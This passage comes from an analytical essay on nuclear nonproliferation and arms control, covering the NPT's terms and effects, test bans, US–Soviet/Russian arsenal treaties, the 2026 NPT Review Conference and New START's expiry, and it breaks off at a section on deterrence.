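Some American officials reasoned this way at the time. Kennedy worried that an Israeli reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons. A committee that President Johnson set up under Roswell Gilpatric to review the policy concluded that the United States could stop proliferation, but only with Soviet cooperation. The two accounts are compatible, since China's test made the problem urgent and Coe's argument explains why the solution had to cover the friends of both sides.

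The Soviet government worried most about West Germany. Serious talks began in Geneva in 1965, according to Asterisk, and a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German participation delayed them until the United States dropped it. The General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968, governments began signing on 1 July, and the treaty took effect on 5 March 1970. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the treaty did not require either superpower to give up weapons or admit inspectors, which surely made it much easier for them to agree.

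### What the treaty requires

The text, as the UN's disarmament office publishes it, has eleven short articles. These are the ones that matter most:

| Article | Main duty or right | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states make them | They may station weapons abroad under their own control |
| II | All other members may not make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices" | Work that could serve either reactors or bombs |
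| III | These members accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material; every member requires safeguards on its nuclear exports | Buyers outside the treaty can keep other plants uninspected |
| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and should share equipment and knowledge | No special limit on enrichment or reprocessing |
| VI | All members pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament | No deadline |
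| IX | Defines a nuclear-weapon state and sets the conditions for entry into force | States that built a bomb too late to qualify |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice; a conference after 25 years decides on extension | Nobody has the power to reject a withdrawal |

Article IX limits the nuclear-weapon states to the five that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. The first governments signed 18 months after that date, so no other state could qualify by testing a device. France and China did not join until 1992, but the treaty treated them as nuclear-weapon states from the start. The treaty could take effect without them because Article IX required ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other signatories.

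The cut-off made the mid-1960s division between states with and without the bomb permanent in law. According to Asterisk, Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967, so it would have missed the date even if the treaty had counted building a bomb rather than testing one. India, Pakistan and Israel can join only by giving up their weapons, unless the members amend the treaty. An amendment requires approval from a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every treaty member on the IAEA's board, which makes it practically impossible.

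In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, the other countries probably gained most from one another's promises to do the same, since a government that suspected its neighbour of wanting a bomb could now expect inspectors to check. Article IV also offered them reactors, materials and training. Article VI required negotiations on disarmament, but it set no deadline and did not require the negotiations to succeed. Countries could withdraw from the treaty, and it would last only 25 years unless they agreed to extend it. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which gave up some of their leverage over the nuclear-weapon states.

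American and Soviet allies had further reasons to sign. Asterisk cites archival work by the historian Jonathan Hunt, who finds that the alliances involved their own bargains in addition to the treaty's public bargain. For a country such as West Germany, American protection mattered more than anything in the treaty's text.

The terms are unequal, and critics have always resented this. But they also made the treaty possible, because a rule that required five governments to disarm first would have met the same refusal as in 1946. Most of the other members had to give up a weapon that they did not yet have.

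### Kennedy's forecast and the nine of today

The best-known evidence that the treaty worked is that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than people feared. In March 1963 Kennedy said he saw the possibility that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. Four states had them at the time, and nine do today. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers give the NPT the pivotal role in halting the spread.

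Kennedy's figure is a poor measure of what would have happened without the treaty, because he was describing a possibility he wanted to prevent. The secret study behind his remark, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given him a month before, was more modest. McNamara expected eight more nuclear powers by 1973, with many others perhaps following as costs fell. The eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had the bomb by then, India tested one in 1974, and South Africa built its weapons later. Half the countries on the list therefore got the bomb eventually, as did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on it.

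Many forecasters of the period wrongly assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability had yet resisted the temptation, but he was generalising from a few great powers to countries such as Sweden. The pessimism continued after the NPT was signed. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to go nuclear, and only three states have built a bomb since. The CIA knew about the NPT when it made that list, so the gap between ten and three cannot show the effect of having a treaty.

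A frightening forecast may also prompt action that helps make it wrong. American officials who expected the bomb to spread put pressure on allies, restricted exports and negotiated the NPT. These policies may explain some of the gap between forecast and outcome, but the gap alone doesn't show which policy was responsible.

The number of weapons programmes governments started is a better guide. According to Brown University's profile of the political scientist Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The fall was large, but it came about a decade after the treaty took effect. Slow growth in membership could explain some of the delay, since only 57 states had joined by the end of 1970, but several other things also changed in the 1970s.

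### Comparing members with non-members

Comparing how often members and non-members of the NPT try to build a bomb can mislead us about the treaty's effect, because governments choose whether to join. Suppose a treaty has no effect. Of 100 countries, 90 have no interest in the bomb and sign, while ten want one and stay out, and five of those ten succeed. Half of the non-members and none of the members would have built a bomb, so the treaty would appear to work.

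The treaty's sceptics mainly argue, as Richard Betts does, that the NPT is an effect of nonproliferation and not its cause. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second part of a CSIS essay, explains why the available data cannot settle the matter. Some countries join because they never wanted a bomb. Others want one but join under pressure from allies or in return for technology. A later government may regret that its predecessor signed but find leaving too conspicuous (Iran's present rulers inherited their membership from the Shah). All of these governments have reason to say they never wanted the bomb.

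Of 13 earlier studies that looked for a link between treaty membership and proliferation, six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Because nuclear weapons programmes are secret, historians argue over when many of them began and ended. Few countries have ever built a bomb, so coding a few cases differently can change the result.

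The most serious attempt to deal with the problem is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, based on the country's measurable characteristics. They then paired members' country-years (one country in one year) with non-members' country-years that had similar characteristics, and compared the two groups.

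In the matched sample of similar countries, a country outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that members were less likely to acquire the weapon.

Matching can only account for what researchers observe, and the most important variable is how much a government secretly wants the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu admit that their model measures this imperfectly. They calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of their finding. That makes it unlikely that the treaty had no restraining effect, but a weaker hidden factor could still account for a good part of the nearly sixfold difference. CSIS regards the study as the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. The figures of 1.14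 and 6.65 per cent are much better evidence that the treaty helped than of how much it helped.

The history of inspections adds some support. According to CSIS, no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all did secret work in breach of their obligations, so membership didn't stop governments from trying. But having to hide the work slowed it, and its discovery gave other governments something to act on. The IAEA could also check that a programme had ended, as it did in Libya after 2003.

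### What else kept the number down

American sanctions are a rival explanation. They have a poor record against countries that are already building a bomb, but Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because the countries with the most to lose from sanctions never start a programme. Those that go ahead are isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions that Washington actually imposes usually fail. Governments' choices can therefore hide the effect of threatening sanctions, whereas they can make the NPT look effective even if it is useless.

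Miller therefore studied which countries started programmes at all, using a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000, new data on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties into law. He finds that countries that depended on the United States for trade and protection then became especially unlikely to start a programme, as his argument predicts, and that the threat contributed to the overall decline in new programmes.

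South Korea and Taiwan both faced dangerous neighbours and had begun work on a bomb. Each stopped under American pressure because it could not risk losing American protection. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, used Taiwan and Pakistan to show that threats can halt a programme already under way only if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions when it began.

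Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that exporters were tightening their rules while Congress was passing its sanctions laws, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Miller's comparison of dependent and independent countries helps, because export rules applied to both, but friendly countries may also have had stronger security guarantees. The threat of sanctions may also be becoming less effective. CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, warned that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes, which gives the next government less reason to comply.

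American security guarantees probably best explain why rich allies such as Japan and West Germany did not build a bomb. They could easily have paid for one, but would have risked losing American protection. The Soviet Union prevented its allies in eastern Europe from trying. Cost explains more about poorer countries, though Pakistan shows that a poor government can pay for a bomb if it wants one badly enough.

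Argentina and Brazil wound down their nuclear programmes around the time that civilians replaced their military rulers, and joined the NPT only later, in the 1990s. That order of events fits Betts's view better than the optimists'. Latin America also had its own agreement, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone and eventually covered all 33 countries there. Asterisk argues that the wider norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees or sanctions. This is plausible but hard to test, because the main evidence for the norm is the restraint it is meant to explain.

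Israel twice used force to stop nuclear programmes in countries that belonged to the NPT, bombing a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007. The Syrian reactor was secret, and the IAEA had largely missed it. The strike seems to have ended Syria's effort, but Iraq went on to build the hidden nuclear industry that inspectors found in 1991. A handful of cases therefore fall outside the treaty's own procedures, but they are too few to explain restraint in dozens of other countries.

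Many of these explanations depend on one another. Bell (2023) credits American policy with much of the success, including sanctions, pressure on allies, and work with the Soviet Union to build the treaty regime. The NPT has no means of enforcement, so it needed governments willing to punish violators. Those governments needed an agreed rule and inspectors to tell them who had broken it.

Even Article IV may have helped limit proliferation. Reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that a civilian programme also makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both effects come largely from policies that governments adopted because they feared the spread of reactors, including the inspections that the treaty made compulsory.

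The treaty therefore probably reduced proliferation, but it was not the only cause. It most likely affected undecided countries, by making a weapons programme riskier to start and harder to explain. It mattered less to governments like Sweden's, which had good reasons of its own to stop, or Pakistan's, which was determined to continue.

### India's test and the exporters' rules

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from the Canadian-supplied research reactor, but India had never joined the NPT and so broke none of its terms. The label seemed more plausible then than it does now, because many engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and Article V of the treaty promised members the benefits. But Article II already barred members without the bomb from having any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, and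 Article V left the explosives with the nuclear-weapon states.

The test exposed a weakness in the rules for exporters. Article III required safeguards on nuclear exports, including equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling fissile material, but it did not list the items covered. In 1974 a group of exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. Several of them went further and helped form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, first known as the London Club, which set guidelines for sensitive exports such as enrichment and reprocessing technology. France took part although it was still outside the NPT, which a stricter arrangement under the treaty could hardly have allowed.

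The group's guidelines are voluntary, but members wrote them into their own export laws, which bind companies. This was a real and fairly quick repair, but suppliers had already delivered many reactors, and it could not undo what India had learned.

Asterisk judges that the controls held up surprisingly well, even against the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. That seems generous, since Khan helped Pakistan build a bomb and then sold centrifuge technology abroad. The controls did make such purchases slower and more expensive, but they depended on the suppliers' continued agreement. In 2008 the group exempted India from its requirement that buyers put all their nuclear plants under safeguards. India could then import reactors and fuel, one of the main benefits of joining the treaty, without meeting the treaty's main duty to give up nuclear weapons.

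### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. According to Asterisk, it had six and dismantled them in 1989. It joined the NPT in 1991 and did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993.

Changes in the region and at home explain South Africa's decision to give up its bombs better than the treaty does. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white minority government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. The government may also have preferred not to leave the bombs to its successors. International isolation had become damaging, and joining the NPT was one way to reduce it.

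Because South Africa had not exploded a nuclear device before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons and could not legally keep even a few. Membership then brought in IAEA inspectors, who could compare its declared uranium with the records of its enrichment plant. Without them, a promise of disarmament would have been much harder to believe. Late rules can thus help a government that has changed its mind, even when they played no part in that decision.

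Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also joined without nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union broke up, but they had inherited the weapons on their soil rather than building them. They gave up the weapons in return for economic and security assistance. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has made that exchange look much less attractive to other governments.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. Article III required its safeguards agreement to be in force within 18 months of the start of negotiations, but the agreement did not take effect until 1992, and the treaty set no penalty for the delay. After the first inspections raised doubts about its plutonium, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

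In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving after all, claiming it had to wait only one more day because its earlier notice had nearly run out. Article X requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that threaten the country's supreme interests, but gives no one authority to judge whether the events are real. It also doesn't require a departing state to return equipment or dismantle plants it acquired as a member. The other members never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

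North Korea remains the only state to have withdrawn from the treaty in more than 50 years, a remarkably low number for a treaty that is so easy to leave. Optimists think even this departure shows that safeguards were an obstacle, because North Korea removed the inspectors before it tested. But the treaty had given other governments more than ten years' warning, and they still failed to stop it. Sanctions were less of a threat to North Korea because it depended very little on American trade and had China next door. Miller's theory predicts that a country in this position will go ahead with a weapons program.

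### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 and ended on 22 May without an agreed document. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, never submitted the eight-page draft for adoption because he saw no consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

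Viet named a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" as a very important reason, though not the only one, that the conference failed to reach agreement. Diplomats said that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the two delegations clashed from the first day to the last.

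By then the draft had lost so much of its content that agreement on it would have meant little. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that it no longer included the finding of Iranian non-compliance, any expression of concern about North Korea's programme, or a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals.

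The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. The United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies. The last agreed final document dates from 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern in which a single regional dispute causes each conference to fail, and concludes that these meetings can't ignore regional issues but shouldn't focus on them.

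People close to the talks disagree about how much harm the lack of a final document does. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not regard the missing document as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The ministry has an interest in playing it down, but it is right that nothing in the treaty depends on a final document. Since the 1995 decision, the NPT has needed no further vote to stay in force, and every member's duties are the same as before the conference.

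The damage is more likely to be political. Governments that gave up the bomb expected progress on disarmament in return, but three conferences in a row have produced no agreed step towards it. In November 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) reported that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. No other member has followed North Korea out of the treaty, but if one did, Article X would give the rest only three months to respond.

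## The test ban and the limits on existing arsenals

The NPT let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their bombs, and Article VI required them only to negotiate. Any limit on those bombs needed the agreement of the governments that owned them. The first such limit, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, took effect in October 1963, 18 years after Trinity. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had together set off more than 500 nuclear explosions.

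### Fallout and the moratorium

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about six megatons (equal to six million tons of TNT), but it reached 15 megatons because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would react. The wind carried fallout, the radioactive debris of the explosion, onto inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

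People who lived far from any test site worried about strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, children drink the milk, and some of the strontium ends up in their bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. Children born in 1963 had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. It was hard to say how much harm this did, but it made nuclear testing a concern for ordinary families.

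In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a complete ban in Geneva. The moratorium was only a set of pledges. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer felt bound by it, though it did not yet resume testing. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. In 1962 there were 178 tests worldwide, the most in any year.

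### The dispute over inspections

The Geneva talks stalled on how to detect a hidden test. An explosion in the air scatters debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, which is how the United States learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Detecting an underground explosion depends mostly on its shock wave, which can look like an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that about 180 listening posts could identify most explosions above five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists soon decided this was too optimistic. They also found that a cheater could make the shock many times weaker by setting off the bomb in a large cavern, a method called decoupling.

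The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It lowered its demand from about 20 visits a year to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev had offered two or three and believed that American officials had told his diplomats this would be enough.

Agreeing on a number of inspections between three and seven would not have settled the matter, because the two sides had also not agreed how large an area inspectors could search or how they would get there. Khrushchev, like Stalin before him, suspected that inspectors would be spies. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators doubted that seven inspections could catch a determined cheater.

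Eight years of talks had mostly been about how to verify a ban on underground tests, and the final treaty avoided the problem by allowing most of those tests. Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the Western powers had offered a similar treaty in 1962, but the Soviet Union had turned both down. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev accepted, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks. The treaty bans tests in the air, in space and under water, as well as any underground test that spreads debris beyond the country's borders. It has no inspectors because each side could detect a forbidden test from outside the other's territory.

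### Cleaner air, more tests

The test ban greatly reduced fallout. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and had dropped to around 0.005 by 2000. Much of the drop came from radioactive decay and from rain washing debris out of the air, but these could only reduce the dose once the biggest testers stopped adding more debris. France and China did not sign the ban, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

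The treaty did far less to slow the development of weapons. According to published tallies, the three original signatories conducted about 590 tests up to the end of 1963 and about 1,200 afterwards, with nearly all of the later tests underground. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) attributes the later tests to the development of new weapons. To win his military chiefs' support, Kennedy had promised them a vigorous underground programme, so the treaty may even have protected the budget for it. The ban made it impractical to test the largest bombs, but by then both superpowers were more interested in warheads light enough for one missile to carry several, and they could test those underground.

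Verification also delayed the next limit. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but under President Reagan the Senate had still not approved it because of claims of Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect two years later.

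### A comprehensive ban without legal force

The Soviet Union tested for the last time in 1990 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, the year negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. The UN's disarmament conference, which works by consensus, failed to agree on the text, so supporters of the treaty took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

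The CTBT cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts nine still missing:

- *Signed but not ratified:* the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel.
- *Never signed:* India, Pakistan and North Korea.
- *Ratified, then withdrew its ratification in 2023:* Russia.

In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th country to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A Kommersant article on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary points out that this would be more than enough ratifications to bring almost any other treaty into force. The test ban treaty is still not in force, and more than 81 years after the Trinity test, no rule in force bans all nuclear tests worldwide.

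Testing has nearly stopped anyway. Of more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades, in India, Pakistan and North Korea. The treaty is part of the reason, since its worldwide sensor network already operates and detected all six North Korean tests. But the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing before negotiators finished drafting the treaty. The end of the Cold War reduced demand for new weapon designs, and computer simulations could replace some tests.

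A late ban also restricts experienced countries less. The United States can draw on data from 1,030 tests and China on data from 45. A newcomer can build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the Hiroshima design, but would find it much harder to make a reliable compact hydrogen bomb that way. The CTBT therefore comes late for the older powers, but it could still hold back other countries.

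The moratorium is under strain. On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the US military to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order went to a department that does not test warheads, and that later statements by the vice president and defence secretary left unclear whether it covered explosions or missile flights. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. According to Hall, the American and Russian moratoria still held as of September 2026.

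Decoupling, or muffling a nuclear test to make it harder to detect, is being debated again. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) reports an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help detect the muffled tests that China is alleged to be conducting. American and Chinese officials have also talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and the United States would be open to discussing visits to test sites, according to an unnamed source in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN report published by Scripps News. Such visits would be a remarkable change after the quarrels of 1963, but formal talks have not begun.

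### What the arsenal treaties counted

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also limited their weapons directly. These were the main treaties:

| Treaty | In force | Limit for each side | Verification | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote means | Expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Missile defences at two sites, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and other remote means | The United States withdrew |
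| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and outside a missile factory in each country | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of a violation |
| START | 1994–2009 | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads | Inspections, data exchanges and missile-test data | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year, plus data exchanges | Expired |

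SALT I limited launchers because satellites could detect missile silos and submarines under construction, but not how many warheads a missile carried. Both sides went on putting several warheads on each missile, and the world total rose from roughly 40,000 warheads in the early 1970s to its peak in 1986. The launcher limit held, but the arms race moved to warheads, which the agreement did not limit, much as testing had moved underground after the test ban.

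The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences because each side would probably have built more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The treaty removed one reason to add warheads, but it could not stop their number from growing.

The INF Treaty went further and abolished a whole class of missiles. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them, with inspectors watching. This had not been possible in 1963, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the foreign inspectors whom Stalin and Khrushchev had refused. Each country could still remove and keep a missile's nuclear charge before destroying the missile.

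START assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads actually on it, but each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) includes the weapons stored at bomber bases and lists 1,796 deployed long-range warheads for Russia and 1,670 for the United States. Both totals exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550, but neither is a breach, because the treaty counts bomber weapons differently.

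Russia and the United States also disagreed about conversions. Both said they had met New START's limits by 2018, but Russia complained that the United States had done so partly by not counting 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers that it described as converted, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026), an explainer from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

None of these treaties capped the total number of warheads. New START excluded warheads in storage and all of Russia's shorter-range weapons, so its main limit covered less than a third of either country's warheads.

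### Why the number of warheads fell

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83 per cent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Kristensen and colleagues write that officials often credit arms control, but that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. That timing is good evidence that New START does not deserve much credit, but it does not show how much the earlier treaties contributed, because START also dates from the 1990s.

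The US stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 11,000 in September 1994, three months before START took legal effect. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev had each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons, without signing a treaty or agreeing to inspections. Russia's short-range arsenal, which no treaty has ever limited, fell from well over 10,000 warheads to about 1,800. The Cold War was ending, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and neither military still had much use for nuclear artillery shells.

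The case for the treaties is stronger for long-range weapons. By START's counting rules, each side had over 10,000 warheads in 1990 and had to cut to 6,000 by the end of 2001. Both did, and inspectors confirmed it. The governments might have made similar cuts anyway to save money, but each would have known less about what the other was doing, and generals on both sides would have had a better argument for keeping a reserve. The INF Treaty also came before the Cold War ended and may have helped to end it, so the effects of the treaties cannot be fully separated from those of the Cold War's end.

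The end of the Cold War probably accounts for most of the fall in arsenals. The treaties made some of the reductions orderly and verifiable, and made reversing them harder while the treaties lasted.

The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to 9,745. This was the ninth yearly rise in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Some of the apparent growth comes from a new estimate of Russian forces. The treaties limiting arsenals never bound China, which added about 20 warheads, for a total of 620.

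### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but its verification had been breaking down for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after which the data exchanges ended too. Both sides said they still kept to the treaty's numerical limits.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. Trump told the New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement. His officials objected that the treaty did not include China or limit Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026).

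No treaty in force capped American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range offensive weapons from 1977, when SALT I's freeze expired, until December 1994, when START took effect. SALT I's successor never took effect, although the two governments observed the limits informally for some of that time. The arsenals peaked in those years and then began their steepest fall. Dmitry Medvedev, who signed New START as Russia's president, left out this gap when he said that the two countries had no treaty limiting their strategic forces for the first time since 1972, a claim that Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026) quotes without comment.

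No binding agreement has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to talks, but later that month his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no dialogue with the United States, according to Vedomosti.

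On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts. Trump said that morning that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to its build-up, and called this "a hard thing for me to do". The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, the state outlet RT reported.

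### What could be rebuilt

Treaties and unilateral decisions took tens of thousands of warheads out of service but did not remove the ability to make more. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States still stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads. It also has the designs and test data. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues wanted to put the fissile material itself under international control, but none of the arsenal treaties provided for that.

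Russia now has an intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, of a kind that the INF Treaty had abolished. It can carry several warheads, and Russia has fired it at Ukraine without nuclear warheads. The treaty had kept such missiles out of the American and Russian arsenals for much of three decades, a long time by the standards of arms control, but it lasted only while both governments thought it worth keeping.

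The Partial Test Ban has outlasted all five arsenal treaties and is still in force after 63 years. It has no expiry date and does not depend on two arsenals staying roughly equal. A government that broke it would release fallout that other countries could detect, and would gain little because it could test underground instead. The treaty has lasted partly because it placed so few limits on the governments that already had the bomb.

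## Why nuclear weapons were not used while binding rules were missing

Late nuclear rules could do some good only because no nuclear war broke out before they applied. In the late 1940s, many people feared that the world would soon fall into nuclear war without a ban or international control, according to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023). Katzenstein (2025) writes in *The Missiles of 1962* that eighty years without nuclear use would have astonished the experts of that time.

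Law explains little of why governments did not use nuclear weapons in the 25 years after 1945. No treaty in force by 1970 barred the five nuclear-weapon states from using their weapons in war, except against members of the Latin American nuclear-free zone, and not all five had accepted that limit.

### Few bombs and a reluctant president

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks. According to *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), he had seen reports and photographs of the damage and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". The halt made little practical difference at the time, because the next bomb would not be ready for about a week, and Japan surrendered before then.

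For several years the United States could not have fought much of a nuclear war. Even at the end of 1949 it had only about 170 bombs. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into western Europe.

Truman also left the bomb in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and reserved the decision to use it for himself, explaining that it was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people".

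Some officials wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build up an arsenal. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech, and Truman told the country a week later that the United States did not believe in preventive war. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for similar remarks.

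Truman's scruples and the shortage of bombs were both reasons for restraint, so it is hard to separate their effects. The Korean War is a better test of whether his scruples mattered. By the end of 1950, the United States had about 300 bombs and its troops were in retreat, but Truman still did not use one. However, he also had practical reasons to hold back, such as the need to keep bombs for a possible war in Europe.

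### Deterrence

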